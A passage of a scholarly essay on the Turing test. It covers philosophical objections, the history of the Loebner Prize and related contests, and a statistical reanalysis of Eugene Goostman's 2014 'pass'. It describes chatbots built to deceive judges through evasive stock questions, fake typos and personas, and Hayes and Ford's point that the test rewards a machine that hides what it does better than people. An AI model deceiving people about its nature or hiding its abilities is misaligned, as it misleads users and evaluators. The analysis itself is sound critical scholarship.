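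The systems reply shows that step 3 needs more support than the story provides, but not that the system understands. Searle's deeper belief is that moving symbols about according to rules does not give them meaning, and that brains produce understanding through their biology. Shieber calls the claim that no symbol-manipulating system could be intelligent an article of faith, "too woolly to argue against". That is rather harsh, though Searle doesn't say what it is about brain tissue that produces understanding. To prompt the opposite intuition, Shieber imagines an Italian version of the room whose replies are clever, amusing and insightful for an hour. If people were then told that it was "just faking it", many would find the remark as silly as they would about a fluent speaker.

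The two arguments against sufficiency differ in how they apply to real programs today. Block, who has also argued against Searle, objects to one way of producing conversation, by memorised replies. No physically possible machine could hold all the replies, so his example has little bearing on real programs. Searle objects to programs as such, so no Turing test result could count for or against his argument, however long the test or clever the judge.

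### French's rating games

In a 1990 paper, French raised the opposite objection, that judges can always catch an intelligent machine by asking about things that have little to do with intelligence.

People acquire a huge network of unconscious associations by growing up with human bodies in a human culture. According to French, these associations affect the answers to certain simple questions in ways that nobody could list and program. A judge who knows how people usually answer can therefore expose anything that hasn't lived as a person. French concludes that the test offers a guarantee "not of intelligence, but of culturally-oriented intelligence", and that it is virtually useless for detecting any other kind.

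French proposed several such questions. In one game, the judge asks how suitable an invented word would be as the name of something. French expected English speakers to agree that "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" a good one for a child's teddy bear. In another, the players rate one kind of thing as another, and French thought people would rate pens higher as weapons than grand pianos as wheelbarrows. A third method uses associative priming. People recognise a string of letters as a word slightly faster if they have just seen a related word, so they should react to "butter" sooner after "bread" than after "cloud". A judge with reliable timings could look for this pattern in the replies.

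Priming is the weakest of these examples, because Turing chose typed messages to exclude such physical differences, and the organisers could delay all replies by a fixed or random amount. The rating games are stronger examples because they need only ordinary text, but the Stanford Encyclopedia entry questions whether people agree as much as French supposed. One of its authors thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a teddy bear because it resembles a rude slang word, and suspects that children would be delighted to eat Flugblogs. It is also not obvious that many judges would think to ask for such ratings.

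The most serious reply draws on Turing's plan for a learning machine. French assumed that a programmer would have to identify the associations before a machine could have them. Children learn them without a list, and a machine that learned from examples might do the same. This matters for programs trained on text, because people leave traces of their associations in what they write. If a machine could pick up enough of those traces, it could answer the rating questions without having eaten breakfast or owned a teddy bear. The questions would still probe human culture, as French said, but answering them would not require having lived a human life.

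This reply does not refute his other conclusion. The test does penalise an intelligent machine for being unlike us, as Turing had conceded. As Shieber also notes, that is a reason not to use it as a goal for research, because engineers would have to spend their time copying human quirks. They also could not tell from a machine's failure what to improve, as Colby had also complained.

### Harnad's robot

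Harnad argued for a harder test in papers of 1989 and 1991, because we don't judge each other's minds by typed messages alone. People also recognise objects, handle them, move around and react to what happens. In his view, our confidence that other people have minds rests on all these abilities together, so a machine that matches us only in text provides only part of that evidence. His Total Turing Test requires a robot that people cannot tell from a human by what it says or by what it does with things.

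Harnad later arranged such tests on a scale. Turing's typed conversation is T2. T3 adds sight, hearing, touch and action. T4 also requires the machine to match a human's internal workings in fine detail, and T5 requires it to be indistinguishable from a human at every level. Harnad considered T3 the right goal for research. He thought that once engineers knew how to build a robot that passes it, no problems about modelling the mind would remain for T4 to solve.

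Keith Gunderson had made a related complaint in 1964. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. In his view, playing the imitation game is only one of the many things a thinking being can do. The usual answer is that conversation is an unusually broad task, because the judge can bring in arithmetic, chess, politics or the plot of a play. This is a good answer for any ability that people can exercise in words, but it is less convincing for tying a shoelace, which someone can describe perfectly and still fail to do.

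Harnad's proposal also bears on the Chinese room. The man with the rule book can do all of a computer's symbol handling, but Harnad argued that the man cannot take over the work of a robot's cameras and limbs in the same way, because that work is not symbol handling. If words get their meaning partly through contact with the things they stand for, the robot may have what the room lacks. Searle argued that a robot would not help, because the pictures from its camera could reach the man as more meaningless symbols, and he could send instructions to its limbs without knowing it.

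The best-known reply to Harnad, made by the philosopher Larry Hauser in 1993, starts from Harnad's own belief that a machine would probably need the full abilities of a robot before it could converse as well as a person. If so, any machine that passed the typed test would already be able to pass the total one, and the extra demand would be redundant. Judges could test the machine's grasp of the physical world by asking it questions.

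Hauser's reply works only if good conversation depends on having a body, which nobody could check in the early 1990s. The language models that passed typed tests in 2025 and 2026 had no human-like bodies, which is strong evidence against that assumption. Harnad's distinction between T2 and T3 is therefore more useful now than when he drew it, although the models' success also shows that he overestimated what typed conversation requires.

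## Public Turing test contests, 1991 to 2012

Hugh Loebner, who manufactured theatre equipment in New York, had the idea for the first public contest based on Turing's game. Around 1980 he had hoped to write a conversation program. In *Why a Loebner Prize*, he recalls realising that even if his program could pass the Turing test, he would have nowhere to prove it. He founded the Loebner Prize to provide a venue, and it ran from 1991 to 2019.

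Loebner left the design to a committee but insisted on holding a contest every year and awarding a prize to the best program, however poor it was. He put up $1,500 for the first winner and promised $100,000 to the first program that passed an unrestricted test. Grants from the US National Science Foundation and the private Sloan Foundation covered the contest's running costs, according to Shieber. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the contest, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired a committee that included Weizenbaum.

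### Boston, November 1991

The first contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Shieber, who served as a referee, described and attacked the event in a 1994 article. The committee knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's own test, so it added two restrictions. Each player, program or human, had a single declared topic, and the judges had to keep to it. The judges also had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile".

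The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement that required little more than the ability to type. Each judge ranked all the players from least to most human-like, and the program with the best average rank won. Each judge then drew a line in the ranking between the players they thought were machines and those they thought were human. The headlines were based on this line, although it did not affect who won the prize.

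Faulty equipment nearly stopped the event. The committee had planned for four hidden humans but could connect only two, and it cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. The judges gave 60 verdicts on the six programs and 20 on the two humans.

On average, the ten judges ranked both humans above every program. The best program was PC Therapist, by the computer consultant Joseph Weintraub, whose declared topic was "whimsical conversation". Five judges classified it as human. Two did the same for a program about troubled relationships by Colby, who also wrote PARRY, and one did for a simulated seven-year-old. No judge classified the other three programs as human. The judges therefore mistook a program for a human in 8 of 60 judgements, or 13%.

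The judges were wrong about people at a similar rate. Cynthia Clay, a writer whose topic was Shakespeare, knew the plays so well that three judges called her a machine, according to Shieber. One of them did so because he or she thought no human would know that much. Seibel (1992), who interviewed Clay and bought the transcripts, counts two such judges in *Turing Test, Etc*. If Shieber's count is right, Clay seemed human to seven judges and PC Therapist to five. Those results look close, but ten verdicts are too few to estimate the difference precisely. The 95% confidence interval for PC Therapist runs from 19% to 81%.

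The instructions may have caused an error or two as well. The organisers had told the judges that at least two players were human, and after the equipment failed there were exactly two. A judge who mistook Clay for a machine therefore had to count a program as human to reach two. Epstein replied that this could explain two errors at most, and that two judges had ignored the instruction.

PC Therapist was a descendant of ELIZA and often repeated the user's words with the pronouns swapped. It also had a large stock of ready-made remarks and reused things people had typed to it (Zimmer 1992, in Discover magazine). When a judge asked whether it made a living by saying unpredictable things, it replied that hope is better than despair and that it would like a little nap.

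Shieber recognised PARRY's trick. Weintraub had promised whimsy from his program, PC Therapist, and because whimsy is a style rather than a topic, the program could not give a wrong answer. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked it. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later, or ask the same question several times. The ban on trickery ruled out both methods. Weintraub then advertised PC Therapist as the first program to pass the Turing test, until Dennett threatened to sue him.

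### Bigger springs

Shieber also objected to Loebner's prize itself. He compared it with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which a British industrialist set up in 1959 and the *Gossamer Condor* won in 1977. Shieber thought the Kremer prize worked because it had a clear purpose and its task lay just beyond what engineers could already do. The basic science was in place by 1959, but engineers still had to combine it in one aircraft.

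Nobody in 1991 had the basic science for open conversation. Shieber compared the contest to an imaginary da Vinci prize, founded in 1492 and awarded each year to whoever flies highest under their own power. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first year. Because a year is too short to invent the aerofoil (the wing shape that produces lift), everyone builds bigger springs for the next contest. Twenty-five years later the head of the committee announces that human flight has made little progress. Epstein had said much the same about conversation programs after the Boston contest.

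Restricting the topic did not make the task manageable, because a conversation about almost any subject can lead to almost any other. Before the contest, the committee and referees had debated which questions would be fair if the topic were Washington, DC. It seemed natural to ask whether the city had any zoos, but odd to ask whether it had many marmosets, unless the question was about the zoo. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees worried about whether the question was still about Shakespeare.

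A program that didn't rely on tricks would therefore need nearly as much knowledge for the restricted test as for the full one, while a program built on tricks would need hardly any. Passing the restricted test would also prove less, because Turing's argument relied on the judge being free to ask about anything. Shieber wanted Loebner to fund an occasional award for important discoveries instead, modelled on the Nobel prizes.

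Loebner replied that a yearly prize would give entrants time to pursue long-term ideas, because there would always be another contest, and that primitive winners would tempt others to beat them. He also defended the springs, arguing that research often has unexpected uses. He suggested that an early craze for flying on springs might have produced a more comfortable coach than the mail coach to Vienna, which Mozart complained in 1781 had hurt his backside.

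The Mozart example is fair, but the reply about time isn't convincing. A team halfway to inventing the aerofoil would still lose to this year's best springs, so a yearly prize pays it nothing until the work is finished. The contest's record supports Shieber. In 1992 the number of programs fell from six to three and, as Shieber noted in a postscript, PC Therapist won again, under the topic "men vs. women". Weintraub won four of the first five contests. *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head to Machine Intelligence Contests* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) quotes the 1996 winner, Jason Hutchens, who advised entrants never to try anything innovative because nobody who did so had ever won. The language models that eventually passed came from research on predicting text, not from the contest.

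### An experiment designed to find nothing

Shieber had accepted the Turing test for the sake of argument and attacked only the contest. In 1995 the AI researchers Hayes and Ford attacked the test as well. Their paper, *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, begins with a rule that psychology students learn early: never design an experiment to detect nothing.

In Turing's game, the machine passes when judges fail to find a difference between it and a person, whereas most experiments succeed by finding a difference. A drug trial starts by assuming that the drug has no effect (the null hypothesis) and succeeds if the data make that assumption untenable. If they don't, the researchers have learnt much less, because the drug may be useless or the trial may have been too small or too crude to reveal its effect. A pass in Turing's game is ambiguous in the same way, because there may be no difference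 or the judges may have asked the wrong questions. To rule out bad questions, we would have to know which questions reveal intelligence, and the test was meant to avoid that dispute.

Statistics can deal with part of this problem. Suppose 20 judges each compare a machine with a human, and 10 of them choose the machine. That result is consistent with guessing, but also with a true win rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. If 500 of 1,000 judges choose the machine, the range shrinks to between 47% and 53%. An experimenter who decides in advance that a difference of five percentage points is too small to matter can then show that judges like these detect no difference that matters. However, adding more judges doesn't help if none of them thinks of a revealing question, and Hayes and Ford are right that Turing's rules specify almost nothing about how skilled the judge should be.

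They also complained that the game registers only complete success and so gives researchers no measure of progress. This is overstated, since a win rate can rise from 5% to 20% and then to 40%.

Hayes and Ford's stronger objection is to what the game rewards. They concluded that researchers who pursued the test would have to build "not an artificial intelligence, but an artificial con artist". In a three-party test, the machine has to persuade the judge that its human rival is the machine, so it must track the impression it makes and hide anything it does better than people. One Loebner winner was programmed to mistype a word sometimes, then backspace and correct it at human typing speed.

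Hayes and Ford thought AI research suffered when people made passing the Turing test its goal. For centuries inventors tried to build machines that flew like birds, sometimes with feathers or a beak. Progress came when engineers such as the Wright brothers gave up imitation and solved the problems of lift, power and stability one at a time. Nobody considers aeroplanes a failure because they can't land on a branch, yet critics dismissed expert systems, which did useful specialised work, because they could do nothing else. Hayes and Ford blamed this on the lingering influence of Turing's test.

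This is a good argument against imitation as a research goal, but it doesn't show that success in the game would be poor evidence of intelligence, because an aeroplane that could pass for a bird would have to be able to fly.

### How the prize changed and ended

The organisers dropped the topic restriction in 1995. In a letter to the online magazine Salon, Loebner (2003) called it a "horrible rule" and asked how his contest now differed from what Turing had described. By then the whole committee had resigned. Loebner told Harnad in a 2001 message that he had afterwards required the program winning the top prize to handle sound and pictures as well.

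One answer to Loebner's question is that the procedure kept changing. According to Shah and Warwick, who had helped to organise several of the contests, judges met the players one at a time until 2003 and, from 2004, in pairs of one program and one human. Conversations lasted from five minutes to more than twenty, so a better result than the previous year's might reflect a better program or just a shorter conversation. Every contest from 2004 to 2009 except 2008's had only four judges, so the share of judges a program fooled could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Loebner preferred journalists as judges, partly because they needed a story.

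The pass mark also varied. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that the aim at the 2001 contest in London was to fool half the judges. The *AISB Symposium on the Turing Test*, a report on a meeting held alongside the 2008 contest, gives the criterion as 30% and derives it from Turing's forecast. Some writers, including Hayes and Ford, had the forecast backwards and put the mark at 70%.

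Most AI researchers stayed away from the Loebner Prize contest. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, offered a prize in 1995 to anyone who could stop it, and Loebner answered that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. In the later years, Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won five times. The last contest, in Swansea in 2019, had no hidden humans. Over four days, members of the public chatted with 17 programs, knowing they were programs, and voted for the ones they liked. Nobody ever won the $100,000 prize, or the $25,000 that Loebner had added for a program that judges could not tell from a person in text alone.

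### Elbot at Reading, 2008

The University of Reading hosted the 2008 contest on 12 October. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics there, organised it with his colleague Huma Shah. More than a hundred people tried the 13 entries in a preliminary round, and five programs reached the final. Each judge then questioned a program and a human side by side for five minutes, on any subject. Turing had mentioned five minutes in his forecast, but Shah (2009) gives another reason for the choice: the programs were not ready for Loebner's twenty minutes or more.

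The organisers also included control pairs of two humans or two programs. Shah says in *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (2016) that no earlier Turing test had included them.

Fred Roberts's Elbot, whose persona is a robot, won by fooling three of the twelve judges who compared it with a human. Eugene Goostman, whose persona was a Ukrainian boy, fooled one. Fooling one more judge would have taken Elbot from 25% to 33%, past the 30% mark. But with only twelve judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 57%, so the result can't show whether Elbot was close to the mark or far from it.

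### Cleverbot at Guwahati, 2011

Cleverbot, a program by Rollo Carpenter, stores what people type to it and reuses their sentences in other conversations. At an event in Guwahati, India, in 2011, an audience followed typed conversations on screens and cast 1,334 votes on how human each player seemed. Cleverbot scored 59.3%, which Shah treats as Carpenter's claim, and the human players scored 63.3%.

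The score is an average on a scale, so it doesn't measure how many people Cleverbot fooled. If ten voters each give a program 6 out of 10, it scores 60%, though all ten might call it a machine if they had to choose. It also scores 60% if six voters give it 10 and four give it 0, but in that case it has fooled six people. A score of 50% has no special meaning here, unlike in a three-party test.

There were also far fewer conversations than votes, so each vote cannot be counted as a separate test. Most voters could only watch, like the readers of PARRY's transcripts.

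The comparison with people is more informative, and Cleverbot did well by that measure, scoring only four points lower. This may be partly because people had written its sentences. Cleverbot resembles a small, working version of Block's table of conversations. The humans' score suggests that the audience was either very suspicious or unwilling to use the top of the scale.

### Bletchley Park, 2012

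On 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of Turing's birth, Warwick and Shah ran 180 five-minute tests at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker. Shah, Warwick and colleagues, in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, explain that they wanted to find out which of Turing's two formats is harder for a machine. They used 30 judges, 25 hidden humans and five programs. Half of the tests were controls, in which the judge met only humans or only programs. The other 90 gave these results:

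| Format | Tests | Judge called the program human | Judge unsure | Misidentification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party | 30 | 5 | 2 | 23.3% |
| Three-party | 60 | 8 | 0 | 13.3% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the three-party test was almost twice as hard for the programs. That is plausible, because the judge can compare two answers to the same question, but 90 tests are too few to establish it. If the formats were equally hard, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four. Without the two unsure verdicts, the rates are nearly the same, at 17% and 13%.

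The 13.3% error rate overstates how often judges chose the program over the person. According to Shah and Warwick's *Machine humour* (2016), the organisers told the judges that each pair contained one human and one machine, but the score sheet allowed them to mark both as human. Judges did so in four of the eight errors. In the other four they chose the program over the person, which gives a win rate of 4 in 60, or 7%, where guessing would give 50%.

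Eugene Goostman did best, with 29%. Judges misidentified the five programs in 15 of 90 tests, or 17%, so Eugene Goostman was well ahead of the others. There were 30 judges, so one more misidentification would have added at least three points to its score and taken it past the 30% mark. The organisers planned another event for June 2014.

### How the judges judged

Dennett had told Shieber that for a long time the prize would teach people little about AI, but something about social psychology. He was right, and the organisers could have learnt some of the psychology before the first contest, when they interviewed applicants to be judges and had them talk to ELIZA on a laptop with no wires attached. By Seibel's account, more than half said they had been talking to a human. Rose-Ann San Martino, who became a judge, told Seibel that she treated every player as "human until proven computer".

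Twenty years later, judges were still making small talk. At Bletchley Park, one judge asked a program about sunshine, holidays and beaches, and decided it was human even though it answered almost everything with "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". Turing's interrogator had set a sum and asked for a poem, but no judge did either in the five misjudged conversations that Shah and colleagues print.

Another judge marked a program as human after it said it could see only colour values and told a joke popular in "robotic circles". She exchanged seven remarks with it and only three with the real person beside it. Shah and colleagues suspect that a judge who enjoys one conversation neglects the other. If so, a talkative program can gain from the three-party format, which is supposed to make its task harder.

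Judges also mistook people for programs, including two of the five hidden humans at the third Loebner contest in 1993 (Education Week, *Answers*, 1994). Shah and a co-author wrote about this "confederate effect" in 2005, naming it after the organisers' word for a hidden human. Clay's case suggests that one cause is judges' low opinion of what people know and how well they write. Judges held her knowledge against her and, if she is the woman Hayes and Ford describe, her long, well-written paragraphs too.

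Judges could also mistake a human for a machine. In one test at Bletchley Park, the hidden human chatted about a superhero film and said that they usually took the train. The program wrote that its guinea pig squealed Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" every morning. The judge mistook each for the other.

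## The 2014 test at the Royal Society and how its judges voted

Warwick and Shah held their next event at the Royal Society in London over two days, ending on 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. The organisers announced the result the next day in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). They said that Eugene Goostman had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, and that no program had passed the Turing test before.

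The conversations behind that figure came out a year later, as Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* (2015) reported. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) printed ten of them with each judge's verdict. Ten of the 30 judges, or 33%, had not identified Eugene as a machine, but only six of those ten had called it human, while the other four had marked it "unsure".

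### Five minutes for two conversations

The event had six sessions, each with a different set of five judges and five hidden humans, for a total of 30 judges and 30 hidden humans. Each judge carried out five tests, meeting each of the five programs once and a different human each time. There were therefore 25 tests per session and 150 in all, and each program received 30 verdicts.

These were all three-party tests. The judge's screen showed two chats side by side, and the judge had five minutes for both. Warwick and Shah (2015) point out in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* that each partner therefore got about two and a half minutes on average. Typing used up much of that time. In the ten published tests, the judges sent 58 messages to Eugene and 46 to the hidden humans, so a judge typically decided about Eugene after sending it five or six messages.

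As at Bletchley Park, the judges knew that each pair contained one human and one machine, but could give both players the same verdict. The organisers had asked them to confirm by email that they understood this. Judges could label each player human, machine or unsure. They also gave each supposed machine a mark out of 100 for human-like conversation, and guessed the sex, age group and native language of each supposed human. They could ask anything as long as they were courteous, since some of the hidden humans might be children.

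It is not clear whether the judges could reread the chats before deciding. According to Warwick and Shah's main report, the judges looked over both transcripts. But in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (2016), Warwick and Shah write that the screen cut off and the judges had to rely on first impressions. Bennie Mols, a science writer who was one of the judges, recalled in *Communications of the ACM* that his screen went blank when time ran out, which fits the second account.

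The judges had answered a public call and included a member of the House of Lords, a Fellow of the Royal Society, a professor of AI and two actors. Warwick and Shah concede in the 2016 paper that most of them were very well educated and "not really the 'average interrogators' that Turing imagined". If this made any difference, it probably made the test harder for the programs.

The hidden humans may have made it easier for the program to fool the judges. The organisers did not pay them, and asked them to be themselves without revealing their identity or personal details. That restriction removed some of the easiest ways to sound like a particular person. The humans also did not have the job of helping the judge, as the woman did in Turing's 1950 game.

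### The boy from Odessa

Eugene Goostman was mainly the work of two programmers, Russian-born Vladimir Veselov, who had moved to the United States, and Ukrainian-born Eugene Demchenko. They began it in 2001. Veselov told the broadcaster RFE/RL that they had wanted a general text-processing tool that might, for example, calculate the price of an insurance policy. They entered the Loebner Prize because it was a simple way to show the technology to the public.

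Demchenko invented the persona and wrote a story about the character when work on the program started, according to The Calvert Journal's *Man vs machine* (2014). Eugene is 13 and comes from Odessa, as Demchenko does. *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize* (2012) mentions his guinea pig and gynaecologist father in explaining why the program won at Bletchley Park. Veselov said in the Reading announcement that a boy of that age can claim to know anything, but that nobody finds it odd when there are things he doesn't know.

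The program matches patterns and prints prewritten replies much as ELIZA did, but it has far more of them. Unlike Cleverbot, it doesn't learn from its conversations. It can look up facts and do very simple arithmetic. When it has no answer, it asks a question instead.

*Who Fools Whom?* (Demchenko and Veselov, 2009), a chapter of the anthology *Parsing the Turing Test*, describes a pattern in Eugene that matched any sentence of the form "I am X." One of its replies was that we are all X in some way. When a user told Eugene that she was pregnant, it replied that we are all pregnant in some way. She asked whether Eugene was pregnant too, and the program, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, said that it was, to some extent.

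They recommend dividing a program's material into three parts. Common knowledge covers facts about the world, and several programs can share it. Personal knowledge covers the character's name, family, hobbies and opinions. Behavioural knowledge covers how to open a conversation, react to a remark and change the subject. The program can steer the conversation by picking a topic, then moving to a related or distant one depending on how the user reacts.

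English suits this method because its word order is fairly fixed and its words change little with their role in a sentence. A program can repeat a user's phrase after changing a pronoun or two. In Russian the endings would change as well, so this would require a dictionary of one to three million words and word forms. Demchenko and Veselov concluded that the ability to keep up a conversation has little to do with the ability to think, since the same program would otherwise "think" better in one language than in another.

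The two programmers had also studied the judges and sorted them into seven types. Some ask what colour a blue truck is and think the question is original. Others are so gentle with children that they give high marks to a program posing as a child, even when it talks nonsense about its mother and its pets. The most dangerous judges for a program chat about everyday things and expect sane answers, but the programmers were glad to report that this group is the smallest. They also admitted that the child personas were closer to "natural stupidity" than to artificial intelligence.

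Veselov told RFE/RL that the team had not prepared Eugene for the 2014 event because new patterns can clash with old ones and make the program worse. It still had Leonid Kuchma as president of Ukraine, though he had left office in 2005. Yet in the Reading announcement, Veselov said that they had improved the "dialog controller" that year. Presumably they worked on the part that steers the conversation and left the program's facts alone.

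### "And I forgot to ask you where you are from"

Warwick and Shah attribute Eugene's success to its having a character, often asking the judge stock questions, and making occasional spelling mistakes. In all ten published conversations, Eugene asked where the judge came from, and in seven it asked about the judge's work. It often asked these questions immediately after avoiding one from the judge.

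Judge 2 began by asking what Eugene had eaten for breakfast. The program refused to answer "such a provocative question" and soon asked about her occupation. She said she was an actress and writer. Eugene promised to read her books "if they ain't too tedious", and when she objected to both the grammar and the rudeness, it told her to calm down. She was now defending herself instead of testing the program, and it never answered her first question. She decided that Eugene was a human who spoke English as a foreign language, and that the woman in the other chat, who had talked about her disappointing school exams, was a machine.

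The conversation with judge 30, who marked Eugene as a human teenager, shows more clearly how the program worked. Eugene asked where the judge lived, and the judge replied, "I live in a prison of abstractions". Eugene answered, "Tell me more about Prison. I like to learn about different places!" In their 2009 chapter, Demchenko and Veselov have a program respond to "I live in Princeton" with "Tell me more about Princeton". Eugene had apparently taken the first word it could use after "I live in" as the name of a town, which would also explain the capital letter.

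Eugene had used some of its lines before. In *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, Warwick and Shah print a conversation from 2012 in which Eugene asks whether it is the judge's hobby to put tricky questions to "little poor Jewish boys". Two years later judge 10 received the same sentence, and also took Eugene for a human. Anyone who reads the ten conversations together soon notices the repetition, but the judges had no chance to because each met Eugene only once.

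Judges could have noticed how quickly Eugene replied. When Judge 19 typed a greeting, Eugene answered "Calm down, please" one second later. When Judge 21 asked whether the guinea pig, Bill, was male or female, Eugene answered "Ask Bill personally, please" within two seconds. Few people could read the question and type the answer in that time, but both judges marked Eugene "unsure". Mols did use speed as a clue. He found one case easy because his partner sent a long reply faster than anyone could have typed it and mentioned its "makers" in the same message.

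The judges saw little of Eugene's famous persona. Eugene mentioned Ukraine in two of the ten conversations and gave its age in one, and no judge learned both. Its foreign English influenced the judges more. Four of the six judges who called Eugene human thought it was not a native speaker, and two of those four thought it was a teenager. Judge 20, however, took it for an adult native speaker.

The hidden humans gave Eugene little competition in these tests. One answered questions about his height, weight and age in a few words each. Another seemed not to know what the Royal Society was, though he was sitting in its building. Judge 21 asked a woman how many left hands she had, and she answered that she had as many left hands as right hands. The judge marked her as a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for human-like conversation. Warwick and Shah had seen judges associate jokes with machines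 before.

### Thirty verdicts

Warwick and Shah describe the judges' decisions one at a time, and the table below groups them. The last column is a recount that is not in their paper. It compares each judge's verdict on Eugene with the same judge's verdict on the hidden human, ranking "human" highest, then "unsure", then "machine".

| Judges | Verdict on Eugene | Verdict on the hidden human | Eugene compared with the human |
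|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 30 | human | machine | above |
| 21 | unsure | machine | above |
| 3, 10, 20, 29 | human | human | level |
| 8 | unsure | unsure | level |
| 9, 14 | machine | machine | level |
| 12, 19 | unsure | human | below |
| 11 | machine | unsure | below |
| the other 17 | machine | human | below |

Eugene's score depends on which verdicts count in its favour. If only "human" counts, it fooled six of the 30 judges, or 20%. The organisers also counted the four unsure judges (8, 12, 19 and 21), which made ten, or 33%. Counting any mistake or doubt about either player adds judges 9, 11 and 14, which makes 13, or 43%.

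The organisers' rule is based on the wording of Turing's forecast, which concerns the judge's chance of "making the right identification". An unsure judge has not made the right identification, so the doubt counts in the machine's favour. That is a fair reading of Turing's phrase, but it does not support the announcement that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, because only 20% said it was.

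Warwick and Shah mention the larger figure of 43%, which follows from an interpretation they credit to Traiger, but they prefer their own. They are right, because Traiger's interpretation gives a program credit when the hidden human fails to seem human. They call their own rule the strict one, and it is stricter than Traiger's, but it is more generous than counting only the judges who called Eugene human.

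Four of the six clear verdicts came from judges who marked both players as human, although they knew that one was a machine. Judges 9 and 14 marked both as machines, so six of the 30 judges gave two answers that could not both be right. Only judges 2 and 30, or 7%, took the machine for the human and the human for the machine. The organisers found the same share for all five programs in the paired tests at Bletchley Park.

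The 33% figure should be compared with how often judges recognised the hidden humans. In the 30 tests that included Eugene, judges recognised the human as human 23 times, or 77%, and called Eugene human six times, or 20%. If judges had been unable to tell Eugene from a person, these two rates would have been about the same.

The last column of the table leads to the same conclusion. Three judges rated Eugene above the human, seven rated them level and 20 rated Eugene below. Splitting the ties equally gives Eugene 6.5 wins out of 30, or about 22%, where guessing would give 50%. This is only an estimate, because the judges did not have to choose. If forced to, the seven undecided judges might all have picked the human, giving Eugene 10%, or all have picked Eugene, giving it 33%, which is still well short of 50%.

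### The other four programs

Warwick and Shah give a rate for each program under the same rule. The number of judges follows from the percentages.

| Program | Judges who did not call it a machine | Misidentification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman | 10 | 33% |
| Elbot | 8 | 27% |
| JFred | 6 | 20% |
| Ultra Hal | 4 | 13% |
| Cleverbot | 2 | 7% |

Elbot's score is perhaps the oddest result of the event. Its persona is a robot, which it did little to hide, yet it fooled only two fewer judges than Eugene Goostman, which posed as a person. Elbot told one judge that it was "honored to be greeted by a human", and the judge concluded that it was human and that the man in the other chat was a machine. It mentioned its "emotion-processor" to the Fellow of the Royal Society, who was unsure about both players. Judge 14 asked for its name, learned that it was E7 and that nobody could change the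 engraving, and was also unsure.

Perhaps these judges suspected a human of acting silly on purpose. They may also have given up on finding consistent answers and rewarded whichever partner was more fun. In the 2016 paper, Warwick and Shah suggest something like this for Elbot's first success, in which the judge sent six messages to the program and three to the man.

No judge called Cleverbot human, but it scored two points because the organisers counted "unsure" verdicts as successes. In at least one of its tests it sent nothing, probably because of a technical fault. The judge typed six messages, among them "silence is golden" and "you make great conversation", and then chose "unsure". Warwick and Shah accept that a program could pass by saying nothing, or while switched off. This is a result of their decision to give full credit for doubt, though they treat it as a quirk of Turing's test.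 A forced choice would remove the problem, because a judge facing a silent partner and a talkative person would nearly always choose the person.

### What 30 judges can establish

The organisers required a rate of more than 30%. With 30 judges, that means at least ten, because nine would be exactly 30%. Eugene got exactly ten, so if one of the four unsure judges had settled on "machine", there would have been no announcement. Warwick and Shah's later paper also states the requirement as 30% "or more", which nine judges would have met.

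A score this close to the 30% threshold is weak evidence of whether Eugene's long-run success rate is above or below it. The 95% confidence interval for ten out of 30 runs from about 19% to 51%, so a program that fooled anywhere from a fifth to half of all judges in the long run could have produced this score. Counting only the six judges who said "human" gives an interval from about 10% to 37%, which also includes 30%.

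If Eugene's true rate of fooling judges was exactly 30%, just short of exceeding the mark, it would still fool ten or more of 30 judges about 41% of the time. With a true rate of 25%, it would do so about 20% of the time. Eugene would have had to fool 14 of the 30 judges to put the whole confidence interval above 30%. If its true rate was one third, the organisers would have needed nearly 800 judges to show that it was above 30%.

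The 30 judges' votes gave strong evidence that judges could usually tell Eugene from a person, but hardly any evidence about whether it had crossed the 30% line. Of the 23 judges who rated one player above the other, 20 favoured the human. If judges had been unable to tell the two apart, a split at least this bad for Eugene would occur in about one in 4,000 such tests.

The announcement concerned the best of five programs, whose score probably reflected luck as well as ability. Judges failed to identify the programs in 30 of the 150 tests, or 20%. If all five had this same true rate, each would have about a 6% chance of fooling ten or more judges, but the chance that at least one would do so is about 27%. Over two events of this size, that chance rises to about 47%. These figures treat the verdicts as independent, which is only roughly true, since some judges misjudged more than one program.

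The five programs were probably not equally good, but if they had been, scores as spread out as these would still occur about one time in twelve. Eugene had also come first at Bletchley Park, which counts in its favour, though if the programs were equal, the same one would win twice running about one time in five. Demchenko and Veselov had already warned readers in their 2009 chapter not to expect a pass to mean much more than that "some bot was luckier than the rest", or that the judges included more simpletons than usual.

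Warwick and Shah see "a steady improvement in the best machine's performance" from 2008 to 2014. The best scores rose from 25% to 29% to 33%. But the 25%, scored by Elbot, came from only twelve judges, and chance could easily produce differences of four points between samples this small.

A fairer comparison uses the same five programs in the same format. Judges misidentified them in 20% of the tests in 2014, compared with 13% of the paired tests in 2012, as reported by Shah and colleagues. If nothing had changed between the two events, a gap of this size would still appear by chance about one time in four. Part of the gap also comes from verdicts of "unsure", which made up at least six of the 30 misidentifications in 2014 but which no judge gave a program in the 2012 paired tests.

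## The argument over whether Eugene Goostman passed

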